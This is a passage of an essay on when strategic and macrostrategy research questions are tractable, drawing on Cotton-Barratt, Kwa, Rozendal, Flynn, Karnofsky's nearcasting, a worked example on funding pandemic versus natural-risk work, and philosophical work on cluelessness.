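
So a 25% chance of eventual success can be a poor reason to continue. The funder with 10 million dollars to give away shouldn't pay for even the first of these years, since a perfect answer was worth only 5 million. Someone deciding how to spend a billion dollars might reasonably pay for many of them. When to stop is a separate problem, but the table suggests it depends heavily on how much money the answer would guide.

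The first year's chance of an answer depends far more on the 40% than on the 1,000 researcher-years. If the funder had estimated a 40% chance of an answer by 10,000 researcher-years instead, the first year's chance would fall only by a third, to 0.58%. If the chance of an answer by 1,000 researcher-years were 4%, it would fall by nine-tenths. Cotton-Barratt's reassurance about tractability therefore depends on the probability of success, p, not being tiny. He allowed that a tiny p would ruin the case for working on a perpetual motion machine. He also added a correction factor for problems that nobody could solve soon, such as sending people to other stars. With strategic questions, people mostly disagree about whether the question is soluble at all, and the logarithm doesn't reduce the effect of that disagreement on the estimate.

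### Do most problems lie within a hundredfold range?

Thomas Kwa (2022) argued in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that a difference in tractability usually can't make up for a large difference in scale, though people often defend working on a smaller problem by saying that the larger one is much less tractable. If one cause is 300 times larger than another, saying that it is also 100 times less tractable is a very strong claim.

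Kwa defined tractability as the fraction of a problem that people would solve, on average, by doubling the resources spent on it. He took 10% as a baseline. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable, but such problems are rarely also large and neglected. A problem ten times less tractable would yield 1% per doubling, so it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to get a 10% chance of a solution. Kwa thought most problems that are soluble in theory are easier than that. Most problems people seriously consider should therefore fall between these two extremes, which are a factor of 100 apart.

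On this scale, the ten-researcher-year question starts at about 6% per doubling and fusion at 7.5%, both close to the baseline. But these figures follow from the chances of success used as inputs, so they don't confirm Kwa's argument.

The upper limit follows almost directly from the fact that a problem can't be more than completely solved. The lower limit depends on a judgment about what humanity could do with a thousand times the resources. Kwa thought that humanity would then have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

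The Riemann hypothesis has since been a good example for him. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations that specialise in such proofs endorsed it the next day.

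In August, there was little sign that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was near. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, though Claude did improve a known result on a related problem. That week, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. By October, AI had proved a weaker version, which Quanta Magazine covered in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and the full proof came a month later.

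So Kwa was right that a famously hard problem was within reach, but this is only one case, and it's hard to say how many doublings it took. Cotton-Barratt's D is a fixed amount of effort, which makes sense if a year of work stays roughly the same, but much less sense when a new kind of researcher does in months what mathematicians hadn't done in 167 years. Anyone applying the simple update in August would have counted Claude's failure as slightly bad news and had no way to account for the partial result.

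Kwa listed several exceptions to his own argument:

- Returns may be far from logarithmic. Clearing a heap of rubbish from a yard costs about the same per load from start to finish.
- The problem may be insoluble even in theory, as teleportation might be.
- There may be no plan of attack. Kwa quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because they had no way to begin.

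Commenters added others. One called logarithmic returns "an ignorance prior", which people should drop once they know something about the problem. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't have delivered a vaccine to billions of people, whereas doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Another commenter had looked into adaptation to extreme heat, found no organisations to fund, and concluded that extreme neglect is often a sign that a problem is hard to work on.

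Strategic questions could easily fall under Kwa's last exception. With 1,000 times the effort so far, people might have a 10% chance of establishing whether faster economic growth is good for the long-run future, but it isn't obvious how the researchers would begin. Kwa's range can't support a claim that a question is tractable until someone has described a plausible way to attack it.

### Half-answers and missed answers

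In the threshold model, an answer that is 99% complete is worthless. That suits a mathematical proof, but strategy research usually produces partial answers that still have some value, such as a better estimate or an argument that makes one option look worse.

Even so, the model fits a single decision better than one might expect. For the funder choosing between programmes A and B, a study had to be right more than 60% of the time to be useful. Research on that choice would therefore have no value until it passed that threshold. Other funders start with different beliefs and have different thresholds, so the same research would help some of them much earlier. The total benefit to all its readers would grow gradually.

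Unrecognised success is a bigger problem for the model. Cotton-Barratt says that failure counts as evidence only "if we would have been able to recognise success". Mathematicians have a large advantage in recognising success. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Computers could still check the code, but no program can check whether a funder should put more money into preventing pandemics.

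Suppose people would recognise a correct answer to the ten-researcher-year question only half the time. After 100 researcher-years with no accepted answer, there is an 11% chance that somebody has already found it and nobody noticed, a 22% chance that finding it would take between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years in total, and a 67% chance that it would take longer or doesn't exist. The next researcher-year has only about a 0.05% chance of producing an answer that people accept. Paying someone to reread the old work carefully might be a better use of the money.

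People can also accept a wrong answer. Suppose researchers have a 2% chance each year of producing an answer that is convincing but false. At the start, they have a 0.87% chance per year of finding the correct answer, so a convincing answer is right about 30% of the time. After 100 researcher-years, the chance of finding it has fallen to 0.11% per year, and a convincing answer is right only about 5% of the time. The 2% is invented, and researchers might get better at spotting mistakes. But if they don't, a sudden answer to an old strategic question deserves more suspicion than an answer to a new one.

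Much strategy research also consists of thinking with little new data, and we have reason to expect poor returns from that. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers a planner who generates many proposals and picks the best. Even if the planner never picks wrongly, the quality of the best proposal often grows no faster than the logarithm of the number generated. If the proposals' quality follows a bell curve, the best one improves even more slowly. On average, the best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

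The planner can do better if a few proposals are vastly better than the rest and the planner can identify them. Unless both conditions hold, it's usually better to stop thinking and get more data. Bostrom's crucial considerations could be an example of such proposals. Believers in strategy research are in effect relying on both conditions, and the second is more doubtful because strategic projects are hard to assess even after they finish.

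### From one question to a whole field

A funder who supports a research group pays for work on many questions, so a single threshold may not describe the returns. Cotton-Barratt argued that returns to a whole field should also be roughly logarithmic. If there are similar numbers of problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, benefits are unrelated to difficulty, and researchers solve the easy problems first, then clearing each new order of magnitude costs about ten times as much as the last and yields roughly the same total benefit.

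Returns can be roughly logarithmic even when researchers don't know which problems are easy. In one simulation, researchers worked on 100 problems at once, each 5% harder than the last. As total effort rose from 200 to 1,000 units, the benefit of an extra unit fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. With exactly logarithmic returns, it would have fallen to a fifth.

The argument requires that no single discovery be worth far more than the next most valuable one. Strategy research probably doesn't meet that condition, since its advocates are counting on a few large successes to make up for many failures. For such cases, Cotton-Barratt recommended returning to the single-problem model or combining the two models.

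Some evidence suggests that returns are logarithmic in established sciences. Cotton-Barratt cited the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States followed the same pattern. Gros's *Pushing the Complexity Barrier* makes a similar case from 170 years of rising life expectancy and 50 years of weather forecasting. Strategy research has nothing comparable to count, so nobody has been able to plot its returns in the same way.

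### The S-curve

Rozendal and colleagues suggested instead that the total value of research at each level (values, strategy and tactics) follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

Two things hold back the early phase of strategy research. Researchers may not yet be clear about the values their strategy should serve, and it's hard to plan for a goal that might change. The field's problems are also vague and tangled, so somebody has to separate them into distinct questions before anyone can answer them. This work is called disentanglement research, and clarifying values doesn't remove the need for it.

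In the middle phase, researchers waste less time on irrelevant questions, and each good piece of work tends to suggest several more. Rozendal and colleagues expected exponential growth in this phase. The late phase begins when researchers have either answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, need information that doesn't exist yet, or belong to a lower level. By then the lower level is past its own slow start, and extra effort is worth more there.

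Their rule of working at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information comes from this picture. A field should settle its values well enough to have a stable goal, then concentrate on strategy until progress slows, then move down to tactics. In 2019, they judged that strategy was the right level for existential risk. The rule applies only to extra effort. They wanted some moral philosophers to keep working on values, because their skills are specialised and later findings might reopen those questions. They also wanted some early work on tactics, because it can reveal strategic problems and lets people respond faster once a strategy is clear.

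Rozendal and colleagues gave reasons for the S-curve but no data. Its late phase is the best supported part, since diminishing returns are common in mature fields, but a logarithmic curve also has diminishing returns. The two models differ on the early phase, when a field's first researchers are the most productive on a logarithmic curve but struggle on an S-curve.

The only measurement that bears directly on this goes against the S-curve. Cotton-Barratt cited a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields, but in young fields it followed a square root, so that four times as many people produced twice as many first-rate contributors. Returns in young fields were therefore better than logarithmic but already diminishing. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure that counting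 contributors is a good measure of progress, and it could easily miss disentanglement, which may be valuable without making anyone famous. Cases like extreme heat adaptation, where the field lacks even the organisations that could use the money, favour the S-curve.

A field's history can also look like an S-curve when its returns diminish throughout. Suppose total effort doubles every five years and output follows the square root of effort. Output then doubles every ten years, which looks like the exponential middle phase, even though each extra researcher contributes less than the one before. Once the field matures and returns become logarithmic, output grows in a straight line, and it levels off when effort stops growing so fast. Supporting the S-curve as a guide for funders would therefore require evidence that output per researcher, and not just total output, rises after the early phase.

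Even if the curve is right, the rule is hard to apply because the early and late phases look alike from outside, with people working hard and producing little in both. Someone who thinks strategy research is still in its early phase will want to fund more disentanglement, while someone like Max, who thinks researchers have already found most of the big insights they can reliably find, will want to move on to tactics. One sign that a field is leaving its early phase is that its researchers can clearly state questions they could only describe vaguely five years before, even if they haven't answered any of them.

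## What makes a strategic question intractable, and can it be reframed?

Researchers get stuck on strategic questions for different reasons, some much easier to fix than others. A question may be too vague for anything to count as an answer, or the answer may be in a company's files, where any senior employee could look it up. Another year of thinking would do little to solve either problem.

### Five ways to get stuck

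Vague terms are the most basic obstacle to answering a strategic question. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017) quotes an example from Ben Garfinkel's comments on a draft, which asks how advanced AI might plausibly develop and how the policy implications of each path differ. AI might improve bit by bit, like the machinery of the industrial revolution, or jump from roughly present-day ability to far beyond human ability. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had each argued for a different picture, but they found it hard to explain to one another what they meant because terms like "recursive self-improvement" were so vague. New evidence can do little to settle such an argument, because nobody can say whose picture it supports.

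Sometimes the question is clear but the evidence doesn't exist yet. Climate scientists have spent decades trying to estimate climate sensitivity, how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Knutti and Hegerl reported in 2008 that the likely range was about 2 to 4.5 °C, with "disturbingly little progress" in narrowing it, and that the upper limit was especially difficult to determine.

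The reason is mathematical. Doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2 °C of warming by itself, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour multiply this by 1/(1 − f), where f is their combined strength. The planet warms by 3 °C if f is 0.6, but by 2 °C if f is 0.4 and 6 °C if f is 0.8, so equal errors in f produce very unequal errors in the predicted warming. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, explained that this tail of high values would remain unless the uncertainty about f had a very different shape from a bell curve. The best evidence would be the warming itself, which takes many decades to arrive. Anyone studying whether civilisation would recover from a global collapse has even less evidence, because no such collapse has ever happened.

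Other outcomes depend on choices nobody has made yet. Whether the American and Chinese governments will race each other to build advanced AI depends partly on officials who haven't made up their minds or haven't taken office. Someone who knew every fact about both governments today still couldn't know the answer. A well-known forecast could also change the outcome, since a government that expects a race has a reason to start early.

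A strategic question can be intractable for one researcher and easy for another when the answer is known only inside an organisation. An outsider could spend months guessing how a large foundation would respond to evidence against its favourite programme, when its director could probably tell them in one conversation. Max, the EA Forum commenter who doubted that anyone could find many more crucial considerations, thought that the remaining strategic questions were either very intractable or required close familiarity with a specific context, such as an organisation's internal information.

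Finally, a question may be clear but offer researchers no way to begin answering it. One example is how much of the total existential risk comes from dangers that nobody has thought of. The answer affects how much of a budget to keep in reserve or spend on general preparedness. But researchers can't sample unimagined dangers, and knowing that people recognised the dangers of AI and synthetic biology fairly recently gives only a rough hint about how many are left.

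### Hamming's test

Richard Hamming, the mathematician whose remark about time travel Kwa quoted, thought researchers should ask themselves what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. But he counted a problem as important only if researchers had a way to approach it, however great the benefit of solving it. He said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity "are not important problems because we do not have an attack."

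This is an odd use of "important", since antigravity would matter a great deal, but it is mostly right as advice about what to work on. The expected value of an attempt is the value of the answer multiplied by the chance of getting it, so an attempt with almost no chance of success is usually worth little, even if the answer would be valuable. In the earlier funding example, a perfect answer guiding a billion dollars was worth at most 500 million. If a year's work has a one-in-a-million chance of finding that answer, the year is worth at most 500 dollars and costs 150,000. Doubling the value of the answer would raise the 500 dollars only to 1,000.

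The Future of Humanity Institute had a similar rule. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute promised in its first progress report, in 2006, to focus on questions "amenable to analysis" where new insights would bring the greatest benefit. In 2016, it listed three conditions on its website: a question had to be critically important for humanity's future, it had to be unduly neglected, and the researchers had to see some way to reach an answer or at least a helpful insight.

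Allowing for insight makes sense, because a partial answer can still improve a decision. It also makes the rule much easier to satisfy than Hamming's, since clever people can nearly always expect to have some insight into a big question. I want the researcher to name their first step and say what they would learn from each possible result.

Hamming's test has a drawback too. If researchers ignore every problem that lacks an attack, they won't find one. Hamming's own solution takes little effort. He said that great scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea offers a way into one of them. A strategy group could do the same with a list that it rereads once a year.

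### Does a tiny chance of a vast gain suffice?

People who care about the long-run future can reply that if humanity survives, there might be a quadrillion future people. A one-in-a-million chance of finding an answer that saves them all is then worth a billion lives in expectation, which seems to easily justify spending $150,000.

The multiplication is correct, but many other questions affect the same future. A question with a 1% chance of an equally valuable answer has 10,000 times the expected value of one with a one-in-a-million chance, so the size of the future can't be a reason to prefer the long shot. The long shot becomes attractive only after people have exhausted the better options, which include acting on what they already know.

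It's also unclear where the "one in a million" comes from. Sandberg describes work with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand on the risk that particle accelerators might destroy the planet. They pointed out that when someone calculates a very small probability, the chance of a mistake in the theory, model or arithmetic can be larger than the probability itself. Physicists at least had a theory to calculate from, but when there is no known way to attack a question, "one in a million" means little more than "not impossible". Someone could just as easily say one in a trillion, which reduces the billion lives to a thousand.

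Errors of this kind can go either way, so the chance of success might be much better than a pessimist thinks. The uncertainty alone therefore doesn't refute the reply.

False answers are a more serious problem. Suppose, as before, that each year researchers have a 2% chance of producing a convincing but wrong answer, and a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. Then only about one convincing answer in 20,000 is right. A sensible funder would ignore all of them, so even finding the right answer would achieve nothing. Research with such a small chance of success makes more sense in a field like mathematics, where people can easily recognise a right answer.

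### Is it useful to learn that a question is hopeless?

Another reply is that even a failed attempt is useful because it teaches people not to work on the question. Suppose three researchers would otherwise spend five years on a hopeless question. At $150,000 per researcher-year, convincing them not to would save $2.25 million of work. But the failed attempt saves nothing if nobody was going to work on the question anyway.

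Failure alone is also weak evidence that a question is hopeless. In the earlier example, the chance of success by 1,000 researcher-years was 40% after 10 researcher-years without an answer, and still 25% after 100. To call a question hopeless, people need a reason why further work would fail. They had one in the climate case, because the lopsided formula implied that better measurements of the feedbacks would still leave a tail of high values.

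In a 2007 commentary in *Science*, the Oxford scientists Myles Allen and David Frame argued that governments can limit the damage from warming without knowing exactly how sensitive the climate is, if they adjust their policies as the warming appears. Allen thought that an upper bound on climate sensitivity "may not be possible or very helpful", according to Cherwell's *Oxford dons challenge CO2 limits* (2007). Knutti and Hegerl likewise noted that the lower limit on sensitivity and the rate of warming, which scientists knew much better, were already useful to policymakers.

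So the verdict was useful, mainly because it came with a different way to make the decision. It was also somewhat too pessimistic, because in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity to 2.5 to 4 °C, though it still couldn't rule out higher values.

### Untangling a vague question

If a strategic question is intractable because it is vague, the remedy is disentanglement research. Flynn, who managed the Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy programme, called the name "a squishy made-up term" and thought AI strategy needed more of this research before most other work could proceed. Nobody could say, for instance, whether a national AI laboratory would be a good idea, and Flynn wanted people to hold off on most policy proposals until the strategic picture was clearer.

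The post is less clear about how to do it. Flynn's best advice was to read around, find a topic and "do magic", and Flynn considered the talent for it rare and hard to spot. Jade Leung, another commenter on the draft, suggested more concrete products. A researcher could model one part of the field, listing the variables and how they affect each other, or break a future scenario into hypotheses that cover every possibility without overlapping.

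We can try this on the question of whether advanced AI will arrive suddenly. "Suddenly" could mean that less than a year passes between AI doing a tenth of research work and doing nearly all of it, that one company gets far ahead of the others, or that governments have no warning. Two people who both expect a sudden arrival may disagree about all of these, and each meaning calls for different preparations. If the worry is lack of warning, governments could require companies to report progress, but reporting wouldn't stop one company from getting ahead. Garfinkel hoped that a good list of scenarios would let people say that a policy helps in scenarios A and B but not in C.

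Some of Flynn's reviewers doubted that disentanglement was so central. They disagreed about how many well-defined questions were already waiting for an answer, and how much answering them would help. A clear question is useful only if someone answers it, so if fifty are already waiting, answering one is probably a better use of time than producing another.

Flynn has since marked the post "No longer endorsed", and the field has changed. In an interview with Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic said AI safety had moved from frustrating theoretical work to large amounts of concrete, useful work for people with all kinds of skills. Disentanglement may have contributed to that change, but AI systems also became much more capable, which gave people real systems to test. A field can also have plenty of concrete tasks while its big strategic questions remain as hard to disentangle as before.

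For questions that are too big to attack whole, Aird, Shovelain and colleagues (2020), in *Four components of strategy research*, proposed dividing the work into these parts:

1. Mapping the space, which means listing the possible actions and consequences.
2. Constructing strategies, which means combining actions and putting them in order.
3. Modelling causality, which means working out what each strategy would lead to.
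4. Prioritising, which means comparing the strategies by how much good they would do.

One of their examples is biosecurity. Paying for PhDs, recruiting senior researchers and introducing experts to policymakers might achieve more together than separately, and the order matters. A funder that assesses each grant alone would miss this.

The division helps a team see where it is stuck, but it doesn't make the hardest part easier. A commenter on the EA Forum suspected that the hardest part was modelling causality. One of the post's contributors agreed, and added that mapping is harder than it looks, because people can easily list some of the options and think they have most of them. To model causality, Aird and colleagues suggest asking what effects similar strategies had in the past. That is good advice for a campaign against factory farming, but there is much less history to consult about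 preventing human extinction.

### Assuming a world like today's

If an outcome depends on future choices, researchers can assume a particular set of circumstances and ask what to do in them. Karnofsky proposed a version of this approach in 2022, when he helped run the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He found it hard to say which actions would make advanced AI go well, because many actions that would help under one theory of how it will develop would do harm under another.

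His method, nearcasting, is to ask what people should do if transformative AI (AI that dramatically speeds up science and technology) arrived in a world otherwise like today's. The name comes from "nowcasting", which includes estimating who would win an election held today, an easier task than predicting who will win the actual election.

Karnofsky's own nearcast was about an imaginary company called Magma. Its leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year by training a system with human feedback on many tasks. They can also delay its release by 6 to 24 months for safety reasons without a less careful competitor overtaking them. Given these assumptions, researchers can ask how Magma should use the delay, which is still a hard question, but they can at least compare specific safety measures.

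Karnofsky gave two main reasons for nearcasting even if its assumptions are wrong. Advance preparation will be especially valuable if transformative AI comes soon, because people will have very little time to think. Researchers can also repeat the exercise every few years to see how their conclusions change. He admitted that this isn't a "good" feedback loop, and I think that's right, because advice can stay the same for ten years and be wrong throughout. One commenter objected to the name "nearcasting" because nearcasters, unlike nowcasters, have no record of successful predictions to point to.

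The assumptions can also bias the answer. If a world much like today's is a year away from transformative AI, it must be about to change extremely fast. Karnofsky expected a fast transition, but not quite that fast. Advice for Magma might therefore give too much weight to one dramatic decision and too little to a long series of smaller ones.

Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, arguing that neither AI experts nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. Planners describe several futures and test each strategy in all of them. If one strategy does best in every future, they don't need to know which future is coming. More often, different strategies do best in different futures, so planners still have to judge how likely each future is.

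### Cheap facts and named decisions

When the missing facts already exist, researchers can collect them. Max thought many questions of this kind would be easy and useful to answer, for example by compiling better data on what goes into AI research or interviewing American officials about how they understand AI. Max guessed that the answers to perhaps 10 to 100 of them would be worth paying significant amounts for, but wondered whether that bar was too low to be interesting.

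Interviews also avoid some of the danger of acting too early. Rozendal and colleagues warned against interacting with governments before having a good strategy. In reply to Max, Rozendal agreed that observing a government from the inside can be very valuable without being very risky, and said the article should have warned about trying to "affect" or "change" things rather than about interacting.

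Research that gathers facts still needs a purpose. Max was much more optimistic about work that immediately helps a large funder allocate its money than about outsiders considering the allocation in the abstract. When research serves a specific decision, researchers know when the answer is due and how accurate it must be, and they have someone to ask about facts that outsiders can't see.

### Dividing a budget among existential risks

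Max cited how best to allocate resources among existential risks as an example of a bad question for outsiders. Rozendal replied that this was almost exactly the topic of a planned summer project. Kristoffersson agreed that it could easily be a bad use of outsiders' time, but was somewhat optimistic about their working on smaller questions that would inform the allocation. "Crucial questions for longtermists", published by Convergence Analysis, starts from a similar problem and serves partly as a research agenda.

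As it stands, the question has every difficulty described above. It doesn't specify whose resources are meant, and some of the risks depend on future choices or are still unknown. So we can start with a decision instead. Suppose a foundation will give away 10 million dollars next year and wants to reduce the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years as much as possible. It is choosing whether to fund work on engineered pandemics or on natural dangers like asteroids and supervolcanoes.

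Next, we can split the comparison into quantities that different people can look up or estimate. Let r be the chance that a danger causes extinction this century, t the fraction of that risk that doubling the spending would remove, and s the amount people already spend each year. If returns are roughly logarithmic, then:

risk removed by the next dollar is proportional to r × t / s

Finding s is mostly a matter of adding up budgets. Suppose that someone does this and finds 200 million dollars a year for engineered pandemics and 50 million for natural dangers. (These figures are invented.)

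Sandberg describes how Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used palaeontological evidence to estimate an upper bound on r for natural dangers. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural events had a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping them out each year, they would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting that long. The true rate is therefore probably lower, at less than about 0.115% per century. Humanity's survival is biased evidence, because nobody would be around to notice if humanity had died out, and the estimate drew on the institute's earlier work on that kind of bias.

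Nobody has a comparable record for engineered pandemics, but the foundation doesn't need a precise figure. Because people spend four times as much on engineered pandemics as on natural dangers, the next dollar does more good there if r × t is more than four times as large. If t is the same for both, that is true whenever the risk of an engineered pandemic this century is above 0.46%. An expert who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 10% can therefore answer the foundation's question despite being very uncertain.

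The remaining variable, t, could easily change the result. If doubling the spending removes ten times as large a fraction of the natural risk, the threshold rises to 4.6%, in the middle of the expert's range. The foundation should therefore study t before it pays for a better estimate of r. It can use something like a nearcast and ask what each grant it is considering would change if a dangerous outbreak or asteroid appeared in the next five years, given today's laboratories, vaccines and governments. Health officials and astronomers could answer parts of that question in interviews.

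Someone could do a rough version of all this in a few months. The original question might have taken decades.

### What the rewritten question leaves out

The foundation has learned how to spend 10 million dollars, but that is a much narrower question than the one it first asked. The comparison leaves out AI, nuclear war and dangers that nobody has thought of. It also leaves out existential catastrophes that permanently wreck humanity's prospects without killing everyone. AI would be especially hard to add because the formula treats each risk as separate, and AI could make engineered pandemics more likely or help people stop them.

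Looking one year ahead also favours grants with quick results. A foundation that asks the same question every year might never train the researchers it will need in twenty years, because their training would look like a poor use of each year's money. It could set aside a separate budget for training, but how large that budget should be is another broad question.

Researchers who choose questions by how answerable they are could spend their careers refining the 0.115% figure for natural risk. In this example, natural risk has the better evidence but is probably the smaller of the two risks.

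Most worryingly, the formula assumes that money helps. If the foundation pays for research on dangerous viruses and one escapes, t could be negative for engineered pandemics, and a larger r would then make the grant worse. Bostrom compared this kind of crucial consideration to a loose magnet in a compass, and a neat list of sub-questions can hide it. A researcher could begin to investigate this one with David Manheim and Gregory Lewis's dataset of pathogen escapes and similar accidents from 1975 to 2016, but would first have to suspect that the programme might backfire.

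## Does research help if the long-run effects of our actions are unknowable?

Records of pathogen escapes can show a foundation only harms that have already happened somewhere. A grant also has effects that nobody will ever trace back to it, some of them centuries away, and these may matter far more than the measurable ones. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, which means having no adequate basis for judging whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than an alternative's.

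Cluelessness about long-run effects is a problem for strategy research even when the research goes well. A study's answer can be correct and convince the funder, yet not justify a change of plan, because it covers only a small part of what matters.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) considered someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. Everything those children and their descendants do is then partly a result of the help. These effects almost certainly outweigh the help itself, and they don't cancel out. If each of 10,000 effects is equally likely to be one unit of good or one unit of harm, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero.

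Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in expectation, even though the actual effects don't, so the person can decide by the effects they can foresee.

This relies on the principle of indifference, which gives two possibilities the same probability when we have no more reason to believe one than the other. The philosopher James Lenman rejected it, partly because the answer can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A book of unknown colour gets a 50% chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much lower chance if we list all the colours. Greaves replied that this objection refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle, and that statisticians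 rely on something similar when they interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect good long-run effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators mainly count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good. Foreign money for health care might also make citizens less likely to demand that their own governments provide it. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

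Strategy research deals mostly with complex cases. Bostrom's ladder of arguments for and against funding nanotechnology is a good example.

Greaves had doubts about how serious the problem is. Choosing a degree course or deciding whether to give up caffeine has the same structure, and most people make such choices without much distress. She allowed that the right response might be to settle on a probability and maximise expected value. If so, cluelessness is a reason to do more research. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) treats cluelessness as having fragile probabilities, which new information could easily move. By the ordinary formula, information is worth most when it is likely to move a probability far enough to change the decision.

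### Probabilities that cover a range

Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that settling on one probability understates how little we know. The alternative is imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability assignments. The set is like a committee whose members each have exact probabilities but disagree.

The committee then needs a decision rule. Mogensen considers the maximality rule, under which the committee prefers one action to another only if every member gives it a higher expected value. When the members disagree, either action is permissible unless every member ranks the same third option above it.

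The funder in the earlier example is choosing between programme A, which produces 100 units of good for certain, and programme B, which produces 300 if it works and nothing otherwise. B is better if its chance of success is above one in three. Suppose the committee's estimates of that chance run from 20% to 50%, so B is worth between 60 and 150 units and the funder may choose either. A study that is right 80% of the time would settle the choice. A favourable result would raise the estimates to between 50% and 80%, so every member would prefer B. If the result were unfavourable, the estimates would fall to between about 6% and 20%, and every member would prefer A.

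Now suppose the estimates run from 1% to 90%. A favourable result moves the range to about 4% to 97%, and an unfavourable one moves it to about 0.3% to 69%. The members disagree either way, so the study doesn't change any decision that the funder could justify. It would have to be right more than 98% of the time to settle the choice whichever result it gave.

So imprecision makes research useless only when the range is very wide compared with the strength of the evidence. Mogensen thinks it is that wide for long-run effects. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which can buy and distribute a bednet for about $4.50, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. Bednets look much better on direct effects alone. But either donation might change the risk of human extinction, and even a minute change could outweigh everything else. If at least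 one member of the committee expects Make-A-Wish to do more good overall, maximality doesn't require anyone to prefer bednets.

Choosing projects that aim directly at the long-run future doesn't obviously help. Mogensen points out that we have no good evidence that such projects achieve their ultimate aims, and that none is coming. He therefore doubts that maximality would require anyone to choose them.

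He can't show that a rational person's range must be so wide, and he admits that his argument rests largely on intuition. He also doesn't insist on maximality. He is inclined to believe the usual effective altruist rankings of causes, but can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty.

The width of the range matters a lot, and nobody has a good way to measure it. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, so a conclusion can depend on an arbitrary choice of where the range ends. In the funder's case, for example, the 80% study settles the choice whatever it finds if all the estimates lie between about 11% and 67%. A favourable result is enough to justify B if the lowest estimate is 12%, but not if it is 10%.

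Maximality also lets someone pass up a sure gain, an odd consequence that Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose one bet pays $15 if an event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But someone whose range of probabilities for the event is wide enough may refuse the first bet and then the second without breaking the rule either time.

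### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni describes two kinds of unawareness. We picture some outcomes too vaguely to evaluate them, and we haven't thought of others at all. "AI takes over" is an example of the first kind, because it covers a huge number of different futures, and how bad it is depends partly on what would have happened instead.

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) proposed a version of expected value that allows for this. An action gets a range of values, one for each plausible way of filling in the missing details. If neither of two strategies has the higher value under every one of these ways, we aren't justified in preferring either for its total consequences. He thinks this is true of every pair of strategies he knows of.

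DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, also titled *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises:

1. To prefer an action on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that a better-informed version of ourselves would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding is in fact that vague.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't ignore unknown effects by assuming they are as likely to be good as bad, because not knowing their direction doesn't imply an exact balance. Discovering one new consequence should also change our beliefs about the others we are missing, and we have no reason to expect that change to be symmetrical.

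This is awkward for strategy research, because macrostrategy researchers hope to find new crucial considerations. DiGiovanni treats the history of such discoveries as evidence that more remain to be found. Someone who learns that a programme they supported may be harmful also learns that their earlier confidence was misplaced. After several reversals, they might reasonably be less sure than when they began whether its overall effect is good or bad.

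Critics reply that people are unaware of many things in ordinary life and still make sensible decisions. DiGiovanni accepts this for problems where we understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded before. He thinks vagueness invalidates a comparison between actions when the result depends on arbitrary choices about the missing details. This test is reasonable, but people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

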